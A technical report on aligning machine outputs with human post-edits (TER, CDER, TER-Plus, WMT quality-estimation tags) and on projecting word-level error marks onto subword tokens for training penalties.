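To encode a bin-packing problem as text, each number becomes a run of that many copies of "a", and each dollar sign closes a bin. Moving the three runs into their bins takes three edits, one per number. Shapira and Storer show that one edit per number is enough only if the numbers fit the bins exactly. A program that always found the fewest edits would therefore also solve every bin-packing problem.

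*Edit Distance with Block Operations* (Gańczorz, Gawrychowski and colleagues, 2018) credits Lopresti and Tomkins with showing that edit distance with block moves is hard. It also gives a fast algorithm whose result exceeds the minimum by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the texts' length. That guarantee limits the number of edits but not the choice of words to mark, so it is of little use for a changed mask. Leusch and colleagues found that computing an exact distance with moves was already impractical for sentences longer than 20 words.

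### The shift search

TER uses a greedy search, which takes the best single move available at each step and never reconsiders it:

1. Align the two texts by Levenshtein distance.
2. List the shifts that meet three conditions. The shifted words must be identical to the words at their destination in the edited text. They must not already match the edited text where they stand. The words at the destination must not already be correctly aligned either.
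3. Make the shift that lowers the Levenshtein distance the most.
4. Repeat from the first step until no shift lowers the distance.
5. Add the number of shifts to the distance that remains.

For the clinic sentence, the search makes two shifts.

| Shift | Resulting text | Distance left | Total edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | on Monday the clinic will send the test results to your doctor | 7 | 7 |
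| "your doctor" | on Monday the clinic will send your doctor the test results to | 4 | 5 |
| "on Monday" | the clinic will send your doctor the test results to on Monday | 1 | 3 |

The search shifts "your doctor" first because shifting "on Monday" would lower the distance only to 5. Moving "the test results" after "your doctor" would also lower it to 5, but the search excludes that move because those three words are already matched.

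A shift that lowers the edit distance by 1 leaves the total number of edits unchanged, since the shift itself counts as one edit. Snover and colleagues make such shifts anyway. They found that the resulting alignment looked more correct and often led to slightly fewer edits later in the search.

This rule fixes the asthma edit, where Levenshtein distance marks all three words. Shifting "asthma" to the front lowers the distance from 3 to 2. The shift counts as one edit, so the total is still 3, but "asthma" now has a match. The rule also settles the tie in the fracture sentence. If the first alignment substitutes "evidence", the search shifts it into place, so only "no" and "of" remain unmatched whichever alignment comes first.

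The mask then depends on how a trainer treats moved words. They can count as correct because they match words in the edited text, or as errors because they were in the wrong place. The table applies both choices to four edits from the comparison of word diffs.

| Original | Edited text | Levenshtein | TER edits | Marked if moved words are correct | Marked if moved words are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
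| possible mild asthma | asthma since childhood | 3 | 3 | possible, mild | possible, mild, asthma |
| chronic mild asthma | mild chronic asthma | 2 | 1 | none | chronic or mild |
| cough fever and wheeze since childhood | since childhood cough with fever but no wheeze | 7 | 4 | and | and, since, childhood |
| no fever but cough | fever but no cough | 2 | 1 | none | no |

If moved words count as correct, TER marks the same words in all four rows as Grangier and Auli's rule, which marks only words absent from the edited text. But TER can also mark extra copies of a word, because each word of the edited text can match only one word of the original. It would still mark one "very" in "a very very small fracture".

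### Limits that keep the search fast

The conditions on shifts remove most candidates, but the program must still recompute the distance for each remaining one. To save time, it uses beam search, which explores only the promising part of each table. The time for one comparison then grows with the length of the text rather than with its square.

The TER software limits how far a phrase can shift, although the definition of TER does not. The default maximum is 50 words, according to the notes by Snover, Wang and Matsoukas (2007) in *TRANSLATION ERROR RATE (TER) 0.10.0*. This limit hardly matters in a single sentence, but in a long report an editor might move a paragraph further than that. The program would then have to treat the move as deletions and insertions, which could mark every word in the paragraph.

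The 2006 study counts a wrong capital as an edit, but the software ignores case by default. With case sensitivity turned on and normal capitals at the start of both clinic sentences, "On" no longer matches "on" and "the" no longer matches "The". The total rises from three edits to five, and "On", "the" and "to" are all marked even if moved words count as correct. Newer libraries have mostly copied the old program. Lightning AI's *Translation Edit Rate (TER)*, the documentation of one such library, describes code that follows SacreBLEU, which is a near-exact reimplementation of the original.

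### Jumps in place of shifts

CDER, which Leusch and colleagues proposed, avoids the greedy search by solving a less constrained problem. The program reads through the edited text in order and can jump to any place in the original, with each jump counting as one edit. It must account for every word of the edited text exactly once, but it can use a word of the original any number of times or not at all.

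With that freedom, an ordinary table is enough to find the exact minimum for the relaxed problem. As before, let D(i, j) be the cost of reaching word i of the original and word j of the edited text. Each cell has the three usual candidates and a fourth, which is 1 plus the smallest value in the table for the same j. For each j, the program first fills in all the cells without jumps, finds the smallest value, and then checks whether a jump from that cell would lower any of the others. The running time still grows with the product of the two lengths.

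The clinic edit takes five jumps: to "the clinic will send", to "your doctor", back to "the test results", to "on Monday" and to the end. This gives 5/11, or 0.45, between TER's 0.27 and the Levenshtein figure of 0.64. The only word to mark is "to", because the program never visits it. But this edit also has a tie, since jumping to "your doctor" and back adds 2 to the total, and so does inserting the two words. If the program inserts them, their copies in the original are unused and are marked too.

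Skipping a passage counts as one jump regardless of its length, so an invented paragraph can receive the same penalty as one extra word. Leusch and colleagues tried several penalties for this, but each made the scores agree less with human ratings. The weakness matters less for a changed mask, which can mark every skipped word.

### Agreement with human ratings

Snover and colleagues tested TER on 100 Arabic sentences, each with four reference translations. Two anonymous systems, one of the best in a 2004 evaluation and one of the weaker ones, had translated each sentence into English. Four native English speakers corrected the output without seeing the Arabic, taking three to seven minutes per sentence, and two of them worked on each translation. Other annotators then checked the corrections and changed an average of 0.63 words per sentence.

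With the corrected versions as references, the edit rate fell from 49.6% to 33.5%. Substitutions fell the most, presumably because the annotators accepted synonyms. Shifts made up about 15% of the remaining edits. Most shifts in the study moved a single word by fewer than seven places. Some of these could match common words by chance, since the search makes a shift even when it doesn't lower the total number of edits.

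The next table gives the correlation of each measure with the average human rating of fluency and meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement. METEOR matches words and their stems and penalizes changes in word order.

| Measure | Four independent references | One corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| TER | 0.539 | 0.630 (HTER) |
| BLEU | 0.391 | 0.579 |
| METEOR | 0.550 | 0.602 |

The two human judges' ratings had a correlation of only 0.478 with each other. Snover and colleagues concluded that it is better to have people correct a translation and count the edits than to ask them for ratings.

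In *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016) doubted that the study justified so much trust in HTER. The study covered one language pair, and its choice of one strong and one weak system made a high correlation easier to get. Its annotators had also learned which edits TER counts and how to keep the count low, which favors HTER over the other measures. Graham and colleagues repeated the test with nine language pairs, 131 systems, uncoached editors and at least 15 ratings per translation. HTER's correlations ranged from 0.543 to 0.779. The correlations for BLEU with corrected versions were significantly higher for two pairs and not significantly different for the other seven.

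Their results also include word error rate, which is Levenshtein distance over words divided by reference length, or nearly TER without shifts. Against the corrected versions, it had a higher correlation than HTER for five of the nine pairs, but its average was slightly lower, at 0.637 against 0.644. Leusch and colleagues had found something similar with independent references. TER scored slightly below word error rate, at 0.548 against 0.559 on Chinese and 0.582 against 0.589 on Arabic, while CDER scored 0.625 and 0.623.

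So there is little evidence that TER's shifts improve a sentence's score. They might still improve the alignment, but we can't tell from correlations with whole-sentence ratings, because BLEU correlates with those ratings about as well as HTER does without aligning words.

### Accepting stems, synonyms and paraphrases

TER matches only identical words. *Fluency, Adequacy, or HTER?* (Snover, Madnani and colleagues, 2009) extends it to TER-Plus, which also matches words with the same stem, synonyms listed in the dictionary database WordNet, and paraphrases from a large table of English phrase pairs that translate the same Arabic phrase. Shifts no longer require identical words, so a phrase can also move to match its paraphrase.

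TER-Plus replaces the fixed cost of 1 with costs tuned to agree with human ratings. On translations held back from the tuning, its correlation with ratings of meaning was 0.787, compared with 0.607 for TER. The tuned costs for aligning words are 1.56 for a substitution, 0.26 for a surplus word and 1.43 for a missing one. In the asthma edit, three substitutions would cost 4.68, while keeping "asthma" costs 3.38, so TER-Plus keeps the diagnosis without needing a shift. (The TER-Plus labels are named from the reference's side, so a surplus word in the machine's output is an "insertion", which this report's terminology calls a deletion.)

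To see what different ratings reward, Snover and colleagues held the alignments fixed and tuned the costs again for each type of rating.

| Type of rating | Surplus word | Missing word | Substitution | Same stem | Synonym | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.18 | 1.42 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Fluency | 0.12 | 1.37 | 1.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| HTER | 0.84 | 0.76 | 1.55 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.07 |

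People who rated meaning hardly penalized a moved phrase, while those who rated fluency penalized it more than twice as much. The penalty of 1.07 for HTER is less informative because HTER adds 1 for every shift. Snover and colleagues caution that the HTER data came from newer and better translation systems than the meaning and fluency ratings did.

Flexible matching can hide real corrections. Matching words by stem helps when an editor changes "wheeze" to "wheezing", which few trainers would want to penalize. But it also ignores a change from "smokes" to "smoked", which matters in a patient's history. Matching paraphrases is even riskier, since Snover and colleagues found "my parents" and "my father" among the pairs with an estimated probability above 0.9.

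### Labels for moved words

Le, Lecouteux and Besacier (2016), in *Automatic Quality Assessment for Speech Translation Using Joint ASR and MT Features*, used TER-Plus to label words for a program that predicts which parts of a translation are wrong. They had 10,881 French news sentences with English machine translations that crowd workers had corrected. Exact matches, shared stems and synonyms counted as good, while substitutions, paraphrases and surplus words counted as bad. They labeled the words after the shifts, so a moved word with a match counted as good. About 18% of the words in their test set were bad.

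Their printed example shows how inconsistent such labels can be. The output "trend" is labeled good because TER-Plus matches it as a synonym of the editor's "movement", but "result" is labeled bad where the editor wrote "consequence". The paraphrase match at the end of the sentence includes the full stop, so the full stop would also be labeled bad, although it is the same in both versions.

Le and colleagues also reused the corrections to label translations of automatic speech transcripts, which the crowd workers had never seen. The share of bad words rose to about 38%. They considered this reasonable because the two sets of translations did not differ hugely in quality. However, BLEU on the test set had dropped from 57.9 to 30.9 with the weaker of their two speech recognizers. Many of the new bad labels surely reflect recognition errors, but others may only reflect a different choice of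 words.

Counting moved words as correct leaves only "to" marked in the clinic sentence. Counting them as errors gives the same five marks as Levenshtein distance, so the shift search changes the score but not the mask. Some later error labels were made with shifts switched off, which also gives those five marks for this sentence.

Neither choice is quite right for training, because a language model writes from left to right. The model began with "on" where the editor wanted "the", so penalizing "on" discourages the order the editor rejected. Penalizing "Monday" is harder to justify, since "Monday" was a fine word to write after "on". The editor moved "your doctor" the other way, toward the start. The model had already written "send the test results to", so "your doctor" was the right way to continue. The model departed from the editor's order earlier, when it wrote "the" after "send", and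 neither choice marks that word.

Counting moved words as correct is probably the safer default when each marked word is penalized, because most of the penalties it avoids would fall on words the editor kept. The exception is a short word whose position changes the meaning. If the editor changes "no fever but cough" to "fever but no cough", only "no" has moved and the mask is empty, but both findings are reversed. A trainer could list shifts separately and count a moved "no" or "not" as an error even when other moved words count as correct.

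## Error labels made from corrected translations

Anyone who turns corrections into error labels has to decide how to treat moved words. WMT, the yearly conference on machine translation, made this decision for its quality estimation task, in which a program sees a source sentence and its machine translation and predicts how good the translation is without a reference translation. In the word-level version, the program has to find the wrong words. The organizers needed thousands of translations with a label on every word, and for years they made these labels by aligning each translation with its post-edit. Each word is labeled OK or BAD, so the labels are equivalent to a changed mask.

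### From a post-edit to tags

The method in WMT's *Shared Task* (2015) stayed almost the same through 2020:

1. Split both texts into words and punctuation marks.
2. Align them with the TER program, ignoring capitals and matching only identical words.
3. Tag each word of the translation OK if it has a match, and BAD if the alignment deletes or replaces it.

Crowd workers corrected the 11,271 English-Spanish training sentences in the 2015 data. Because only identical words match, a harmless synonym gets the same tag as a serious mistranslation. Ignoring capitals hides a few real errors, since German "sie" means "she" or "they" but "Sie" means "you".

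The 2018 edition of WMT's *Shared Task* added a tag for each of the N + 1 gaps in a translation of N words, for 2N + 1 tags in all. A gap is BAD if the post-edit has one or more extra words there. When a doctor adds the missing "no" to "evidence of fracture", the first gap becomes BAD, so the tags show an omission that the changed mask does not.

WMT's *Shared Task* (2019) illustrates the format with a German sentence from a software manual:

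- translation: "anschließend wird in jeder Methode die übergeordnete Superclass-Version von selbst aufgerufen ."
- post-edit: "anschließend wird in jeder Methode die Superclass-Version dieser Methode aufgerufen ."

The editor cut "übergeordnete" ("parent") and changed "von selbst" ("by itself") to "dieser Methode" ("of this method"). The translation has 25 tags, one for each of its 12 words (counting the full stop) and 13 gaps. Only the tags for "übergeordnete", "von" and "selbst" are BAD.

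Every gap is OK because the alignment pairs the two new words with the two old ones. A word diff has no substitutions, so it would mark the same three words but also treat "dieser Methode" as an insertion, making one gap BAD. A BAD gap in the WMT data therefore means that the editor's new words outnumbered the old ones at that point. The translation may have left something out, or the editor may have used more words to say the same thing.

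Wei, Utsuro and Nagata (2022, *Extending Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Assistance*) argued that the BAD tag is ambiguous because it doesn't tell an editor whether to replace, insert or delete something. They proposed a separate tag for each operation. When they tried their own models on the test sentences of WMT's 2020 task, they got their best score by tagging every gap OK. Few gaps are BAD, so ignoring omissions lowers the score only slightly.

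### Moved words and the "-d 0" setting

According to the task descriptions for 2015, 2018 and 2019, the organizers ran the TER program with the option "-d 0", which switches off the shift search, so moved words count as deleted in one place and inserted in another. They say they did this "to avoid introducing noise in the annotation". They give no example of this noise, but one likely source is common words that the search matches by chance.

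Switching shifts off also has a drawback. In the clinic sentence, it gives a BAD label to four words that the editor only moved and to the gap after "send".

HTER, the sentence-level score in the same data, does allow shifts, so the clinic sentence's score would be based on three edits and its word tags on seven. A program trained to predict both learns from two different alignments of the same pair of sentences.

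In 2020, WMT took its post-edits from a new collection that Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) describe in *MLQE-PE*. They report computing the shortest edit distance with the TER program but don't mention shifts. WMT's *Shared Task* (2020) again gives the "-d 0" option, which disables shifts, for English-German and English-Chinese, the two language pairs with word tags that year. Specia, Blain and colleagues (2020) confirm in *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* that they disabled shifts.

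### One editor for each language

MLQE-PE consists mostly of Wikipedia sentences. For German and Chinese, Fomicheva and colleagues favored sentences unlike the translation systems' training data, so that the collection would include enough poor translations. Two people corrected the translations for the 2020 task, one for each language, so each editor's habits affect every tag for that language.

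The amount of editing varied widely within the collection. According to Specia and colleagues, the average HTER in the 2020 data was 0.32 for English-German and 0.62 for English-Chinese. A further 1,000 sentences per pair, set aside for the 2021 task, averaged only 0.18 and 0.23, although the same systems had translated them. Fomicheva and colleagues don't explain the drop. A different editor, different instructions or, for Chinese, a different way of splitting text into words could explain it.

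Professional translators also rated every translation from 0 to 100. On the 2021 sentences, the correlation between these ratings and HTER was −0.42 for English-German and −0.21 for English-Chinese. It would be close to −1 if more editing always meant a worse translation.

In two English-Chinese examples, the translation that raters scored higher was also edited more heavily. The source "The two battled to a standstill and eventually rendered one another comatose" had a rather literal translation that kept the meaning, and the raters gave it 73. The editor rewrote it so thoroughly that its HTER was 1.00. In the other example, a man in a cage "enjoys rubbing the rusted bars", but the translation has him rubbing a rusted pub. The raters gave this 33, while its HTER was only 0.33. The editor corrected "pub" and also replaced one verb meaning "rub" with another, and exact matching counts the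 two changes equally.

### What translators marked

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement*, had people mark errors directly in the same English-German and English-Chinese translations. They called the result HJQE. The annotators were eleven graduate students of translation, six for German and five for Chinese, who saw the source and the translation but not the post-edit. They were told to mark any word, phrase, clause or sentence that distorted the meaning or broke the grammar, and to ignore minor mismatches such as synonyms and punctuation.

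Two people marked each sentence. If they disagreed, two others marked it, and so on until a pair agreed. Another translator then checked 400 sentences to make sure that accuracy was above 98%.

In the table, a span is an unbroken run of BAD words. The percentages come from 7,000 training sentences per language pair, and the other rows from 1,000 validation sentences. The last row is the number of BAD words divided by the number of spans.

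| | German, from post-edits | German, marked by translators | Chinese, from post-edits | Chinese, marked by translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAD words | 28.15% | 9.62% | 54.33% | 16.62% |
| BAD gaps | 4.59% | 0.54% | 8.04% | 0.27% |
| Sentences with no BAD span | 78 | 468 | 5 | 499 |
| Sentences with more than two | 412 | 61 | 636 | 40 |
| Average words per span | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

(Fomicheva and colleagues report lower shares of BAD tags, 16.02% and 30.53%, because they count words and gaps together.)

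These totals show that the translators left at least 66% of the older BAD words unmarked in German and at least 69% in Chinese. The shares would be that low only if every word the translators marked was also BAD in the older labels. A trainer who penalized every BAD word from the post-edits would mostly penalize words that the translators had no objection to.

One disagreement involves a moved phrase. The source is "It is happy for me to be asked to speak here", and the Chinese translation means "I am so happy to be asked to speak here". The editor reordered the translation as "Being invited to talk here makes me so happy".

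| Translation | 我 | 很 | 高兴 | 被 | 要求 | 在 | 这里 | 发言 | 。 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | I | very | happy | (passive) | asked | at | here | speak | . |
| From post-edit | BAD | BAD | BAD | OK | BAD | OK | OK | BAD | OK |
| By translators | OK | OK | OK | OK | OK | OK | OK | OK | OK |

The first three words are BAD only because they moved, and the other two because the editor chose synonyms. The alignment behind Yang and colleagues' tags needs eight edits. Pairing the words by position also needs eight, a tie they don't mention, and would mark everything except the full stop as BAD.

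Yang and colleagues also argue that the alignment breaks up errors that belong together. When a whole clause is wrong, the program still matches small words in it, which leaves scattered OK tags inside the error.

Their opening example is less clear on this point. The source is "the last conquistador then rides on with his sword drawn", and the translation has the conquistador riding on his sword. In the post-edit, he rides a horse and draws his sword. Seven of the translation's nine words are BAD, and only "last" and "conquistador" are OK, so the wrong clause is tagged as one unbroken error. Both versions contain the word for "sword", and an alignment that matches it also needs nine edits, but it would tag "sword" as OK and split the error in two. Whether the error is split therefore depends on how the program breaks the tie. The full stop is also BAD, only because the translation ends with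 a Western full stop and the post-edit with a Chinese one.

A better example is "The Zaporizhian Hetman was then dispatched to Istanbul, and impaled on hooks". In the Chinese translation, he is "bumped" on a hook. The editor changed the verb to "nailed" and replaced one word for "hook" with another. These edits make "bumped" and "hook" BAD, while the passive marker and the two words that together mean "on" stay OK. The translators marked all five words as one error. The editor also replaced the Chinese spelling of the name with Latin letters, which added five more BAD tags, but the translators accepted the Chinese spelling.

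It isn't obvious that the scattered tags are a fault when they are used for training, though Yang and colleagues treat them as one. The passive marker was a good start for "was impaled", so penalizing it would discourage the right translation along with the wrong one. A person marks a clause to show a reader where the problem is, which is a different task from choosing the tokens to make less likely.

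Broken-up clauses also explain less of the overall difference than these examples suggest. If they were the main cause, the translators' spans would be much longer than the alignment's, but they are only slightly longer in Chinese and are slightly shorter in German. Most of the drop in the number of spans seems to come from passages where the translators marked nothing.

### Why the two sets of labels differ

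The alignment causes some of the extra BAD tags. "I very happy" is in both versions of the Chinese sentence, and a method that allowed shifts and counted moved words as correct would have left it unmarked. A different tie-breaking rule would have left the conquistador's "sword" unmarked too. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the extra tags come from the alignment.

Other tags accurately record unnecessary changes, such as the editor replacing "asked" with "invited" or respelling the Hetman's name. A better alignment can't remove these tags, because the words did change. With one editor per language, a single person's preferences could produce many of them.

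The translators' instructions account for another part of the fall in BAD words. Yang and colleagues told them not to mark synonyms or punctuation, which was bound to reduce the number however good the alignment was. The rule about disagreements may have reduced it further, because two people who mark the same error may still disagree about where it begins and ends, whereas they agree completely if neither marks anything. This effect could be quite large, since translators in *Correct Me If You Can* agreed less about which words to mark than about which to correct.

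One could separate these causes by asking the translators to correct only the errors they had marked, and then aligning those corrections with the original translations. Any BAD word outside the marked errors would then come from a mistake in the alignment, or from changes that the correction made necessary elsewhere in the sentence. HJQE has no such corrections, so the fall from 54.33% to 16.62% does not measure how often the alignment is wrong.

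An edit of taste, such as replacing "asked" with "invited", is useful information when training a model to write like a particular editor, but it's noise if the aim is to remove mistakes.

### Correcting the tags automatically

Seven thousand labeled sentences are not many, so researchers often train a quality estimation model on artificial labels first. They machine-translate the source side of a large bilingual collection, treat the existing human translation as a post-edit, and generate the tags with the TER program. This makes the problem worse, because the human translators never saw the machine's output and had no reason to keep its wording. Yang and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up such tags.

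They call the first one tag refinement. It starts from the BAD spans and tries to clear the harmless ones:

1. Pair the phrases of the machine translation with those of the human translation, using a statistical word aligner that allows phrases to change places.
2. Replace a BAD span with its partner from the human translation.
3. Measure how much this changes the sentence's perplexity, which is a language model's score for how unexpected a text is.
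4. If the perplexity changes by less than 1.0 in either direction, change the tags to OK. Otherwise, leave them BAD.

A moved phrase always becomes OK, because it is swapped for an identical phrase and the perplexity stays the same. In the example about being asked to speak, this applies to "I very happy". Replacing one word for "speak" with the other changes the perplexity from 20.91 to 21.38, so the replaced word also becomes OK. Replacing "asked" with "invited" changes the perplexity by 10.89, so "asked" stays BAD, although the translators had accepted it.

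The method can also miss a serious error. The language model is given only the translation, not the source, and perplexity measures how natural a sentence is rather than what it means. "Left lung" and "right lung" are about equally natural, so swapping one for the other could easily pass the test.

The second method, tree-based annotation, discards the TER tags and starts from grammar. A parser divides the translation into nested phrases. The program swaps each phrase for its partner, divides the change in perplexity by the number of words in the phrase, and ranks the phrases by the result. It marks a phrase BAD if the swap lowers perplexity by more than 3 per word and the phrase doesn't overlap with one ranked above it. (The printed formula takes the absolute value of the change and asks for it to be below −3, which is impossible, so this is presumably a misprint.)

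In the Hetman example, replacing the five-word clause lowers the perplexity by 101.18. Replacing only its last four words produces the same sentence, so the drop is the same. Per word, the drop is 20.24 for the five-word phrase and 25.30 for the four-word phrase, so the shorter phrase ranks first. The program marks "bumped on the hook" as one phrase and leaves out only the passive marker, which the translators had included. But this method also misses fluent mistakes, because it marks a phrase only when the human wording is clearly more natural.

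To test the tags, Yang and colleagues trained a model on them and then on the translators' marks. The table shows the model's agreement with the translators on 1,000 test sentences per language pair, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient times 100. A score of 100 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Artificial labels used first | English-German | English-Chinese |
|---|---|---|
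| None | 26.29 | 38.56 |
| TER tags | 24.82 | 39.09 |
| TER tags after refinement | 27.54 | 40.35 |
| Tree-based tags | 27.67 | 41.33 |

Compared with using no artificial labels, the uncorrected tags made results worse in German and only slightly better in Chinese. Tree-based tags scored 2.85 points higher than uncorrected ones in German and 2.24 points higher in Chinese. Their gains over using no artificial labels were 1.38 and 2.77 points, a small improvement for a large amount of extra data.

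The gains were also uneven. Without training on the translators' marks, tree-based tags scored worse than plain TER tags in German (8.94 against 9.52) but much better in Chinese (21.53 against 15.17). A separate score for finding whole error spans rose in German with both methods. In Chinese, compared with using no artificial labels, tree-based tags raised this score from 26.66 to 27.21 on the test sentences but lowered it from 29.84 to 28.17 on the validation sentences. Refinement lowered it on both sets. These span scores give little support to the idea that the corrections repair broken-up errors in Chinese.

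Yang and colleagues name three sources of bad corrections: noise in the bilingual collection, mistakes by the word aligner, and perplexity scores that aren't sensitive enough to a change.

The result also depends on which labels count as correct. On the Chinese validation sentences, a model trained only on the translators' marks scored 45.76 against those marks and 23.68 against the post-edit tags. A model trained only on the post-edit tags scored 22.49 against the marks and 46.81 against the tags. For predicting the post-edit tags, plain TER tags were the best artificial labels, scoring 53.25 compared with 48.24 for refined tags and 48.58 for tree-based ones. The corrections bring the labels closer to the translators' marks but further from an editor's changes.

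Translators who had not worked on HJQE rated two models' output from 1 to 5 on 100 sentences per language pair. The model with corrected tags averaged 3.47 for German and 3.81 for Chinese, while the model with TER tags averaged 2.86 and 2.96. But the higher-rated model was also trained on the translators' marks and the other on post-edit tags, so the ratings don't show how much the automatic corrections contributed.

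### Direct marking in later tasks

WMT began to move away from post-edits in 2022. Zerva, Blain and colleagues (2022), in *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, explain that ratings and post-edits can obscure where an error is and how much it matters. For English-German, English-Russian and Chinese-English, the organizers used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which an expert highlights each error in the translation and records its type and severity. Every word inside a highlighted error gets the label BAD.

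Some language pairs, including English-Czech and English-Japanese, kept tags made from post-edits. CodaLab's *QE shared task 2023 Task 1* (2023) still accepted entries both for these pairs and for pairs that didn't use such tags.

The 2022 task also dropped the separate gap tags. Instead, it marked the word after an omission as BAD, or marked an extra token at the end of the translation if the missing words belonged there. Marking the next word penalizes a word the editor kept, as in the "evidence of fracture" example. The end token handles omissions at the end well, and it would work in training too, because a language model also produces a token to end its text. Penalizing that token would discourage the model from stopping too soon.

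Data with directly marked errors didn't always include omissions. According to WMT, the 2022 training data for English-German and Chinese-English had no word-level information about missing words, so none of their BAD tags came from omissions. The English-Russian data did include this information.

By 2025, WMT had merged quality estimation with its translation metrics task. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that people marked errors directly for all 16 language pairs. Fourteen pairs used Error Span Annotation, in which annotators highlight errors, label them minor or major, and rate the whole translation, but don't have to name the type of error. The other two used MQM. Programs still had trouble locating errors and judging their severity, and did much worse than human annotators.

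WMT (2026) requires programs to mark the first and last character of each error and rate its severity, and takes the correct answers from human annotations. A separate field records whether the translation leaves something out, so a program that finds an omission no longer has to mark a neighboring word as an error. Unlike the old gap tags, this field doesn't record where the omission is.

Scoring has also changed, because two people can mark the same error but disagree about where it starts and ends. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, point out that the field had no established way to measure how well a program detects errors. The 2026 task uses a version of their measure that pairs each predicted error with at most one human-marked error and gives partial credit for the share of characters that overlap. Minor errors count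 a quarter as much as major ones.

Overlap scores suit a contest, where a span that is one word off should lose only a little credit. With a training penalty there is no partial credit, because each token at the edge of a span either gets the penalty or doesn't.

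## From changed words to subword tokens

WMT's older labels apply to words, and its newer ones apply to spans of characters. A language model assigns probabilities to subword tokens, so a trainer who wants to penalize the labeled text needs a projection rule, which converts these labels into token labels.

Suppose a model writes "has hypertension" (high blood pressure) and the doctor changes it to "has hypotension" (low blood pressure). Any sensible word alignment marks only "hypertension". But the model may have written that word as two tokens, and the projection rule determines which of them get the penalty.

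### How tokenizers split words

Most language models use byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program splits a large collection of text into bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens into a new token (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

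A word's first token usually includes the space before it, so "has asthma" might become `has` and `_asthma`, where the underscore stands for the space. At the start of a text there is no space, so the same word becomes `asthma`, a different token with a different ID. The capitalized form `Asthma` is different again and, because it is rarer, may split into more tokens.

Punctuation can cause problems both when splitting text into words and when matching changes to tokens. A program that splits text only at spaces treats "asthma," as one word, so if an editor removes the comma, the program marks the whole word as changed. Tokenizers usually keep the comma separate from the letters, but they can join two punctuation marks, such as a closing bracket and a full stop, into one token. If the editor changes only the full stop, the change covers only part of that token.

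Changing a letter or two can also change the whole split. A tokenizer might split "hypertension" into `_hyper` and `tension`, but "hypotension" into `_hyp`, `ot` and `ension`, because the "o" merges with the "t" before the "t" can join the letters after it. The two words share their last seven letters but not a single token. (These splits, like the others below, are illustrative. Real ones vary between tokenizers.)

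### Projecting marks through character offsets

One way to get a changed mask for tokens is to align the words first and then use character positions, or offsets, to find the matching tokens:

1. Align the two texts and record where each changed word of the original starts and ends.
2. Decode the original's tokens one at a time and record where each of them starts and ends.
3. Apply the projection rule to every token that overlaps a changed word.

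In "has hypertension", counting characters from 0, the changed word covers positions 4 to 15. The token `_hyper` covers 3 to 8, and `tension` covers 9 to 15. Aligning characters instead of words would mark only the "er" at positions 7 and 8, since only those characters have to be removed. The table shows how four possible rules apply to each kind of mark.

| A token counts as changed if | Whole word marked | Only "er" marked |
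|---|---|---|
| any of its characters changed | `_hyper`, `tension` | `_hyper` |
| all of its characters changed | `tension` | none |
| all of its characters changed, ignoring spaces | `_hyper`, `tension` | none |
| it is the first token of a changed word | `_hyper` | `_hyper` |

The second row shows an easy mistake. The space in `_hyper` lies outside the marked word, so the token fails a literal "all characters" test. The same test would miss the first token of every word in the middle of a sentence. The "any" rule marks too much when a person highlights an error and the space after it, because that space belongs to the next word's first token, which then gets a penalty too.

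Marking both tokens of "hypertension" penalizes `tension`, even though it was a good way to continue after `_hyper`. This makes other words that begin with "hyper" more likely, which the doctor did not ask for. The first-token rule avoids this problem, but it fails if the doctor's correction is "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar), because it then penalizes `_hyper`, which was right, instead of `tension`.

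A better rule for training is probably to find the first character at which the old word and its replacement differ, and mark the old word's token that contains it. When "hypertension" is replaced, this marks `_hyper` if the new word is "hypotension" and `tension` if it is "hyperglycemia". The rule needs an alignment that pairs old words with new ones, which a plain word diff doesn't provide. It also marks nothing when the editor only adds an ending, as in "fracture" to "fractures", because the model's mistake was an omission: it ended the word too soon.

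### Aligning the tokens themselves

The other method aligns the two lists of token IDs directly. The result has one entry per token, so no projection rule is needed.

When an editor changes "possible mild asthma" to "asthma since childhood", a word diff keeps "asthma". A diff of token IDs compares `_asthma` with `asthma`, finds no match and marks all three original words, so the penalty falls on the diagnosis again. Adding a space to the front of both texts fixes this case, but not the capitalized version, where "Possible mild asthma" becomes "Asthma since childhood". One solution is to ignore leading spaces and capitalization when comparing tokens, but keep the original IDs for training.

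When an edit changes "hypertension" to "hypotension", a token alignment marks both tokens of the original word because the two splits share no tokens. If the tokenizer split the new word into `_hypo` and `tension`, the alignment would mark only `_hyper`. The mask therefore depends on how the tokenizer splits a word that the model never wrote. Token alignments can also match endings by accident, such as the `ing` of "wheezing" with the `ing` of an unrelated word. This divides one replaced word into a changed part and a kept part, though it may do little harm, since `ing` was probably the right way to finish the word.

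Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, used this approach to improve COMET, a trained program that scores a translation using its source and a reference translation. COMET sometimes fails to detect serious mistakes in names and numbers. They aligned each translation with its reference using the TER procedure, working on subword tokens instead of words "for simplicity", and tagged every token OK or BAD. COMET then learned a numerical representation of each tag and combined it with that of the translation.

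They compared this with two other ways to make COMET more sensitive to mistakes. One added artificial errors to its training data, and the other supplied it with whole-sentence scores from BLEU and chrF, a measure of shared character sequences. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings, averaged over three language pairs and four kinds of text. It also gives results from DEMETR, which tests whether a metric scores a translation above a copy with one added mistake.

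| Version of COMET | Correlation with ratings | DEMETR correlation | DEMETR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.321 | 0.875 | 93.74% |
| With artificial errors in training | 0.322 | 0.873 | 93.65% |
| With sentence scores | 0.323 | 0.912 | 95.59% |
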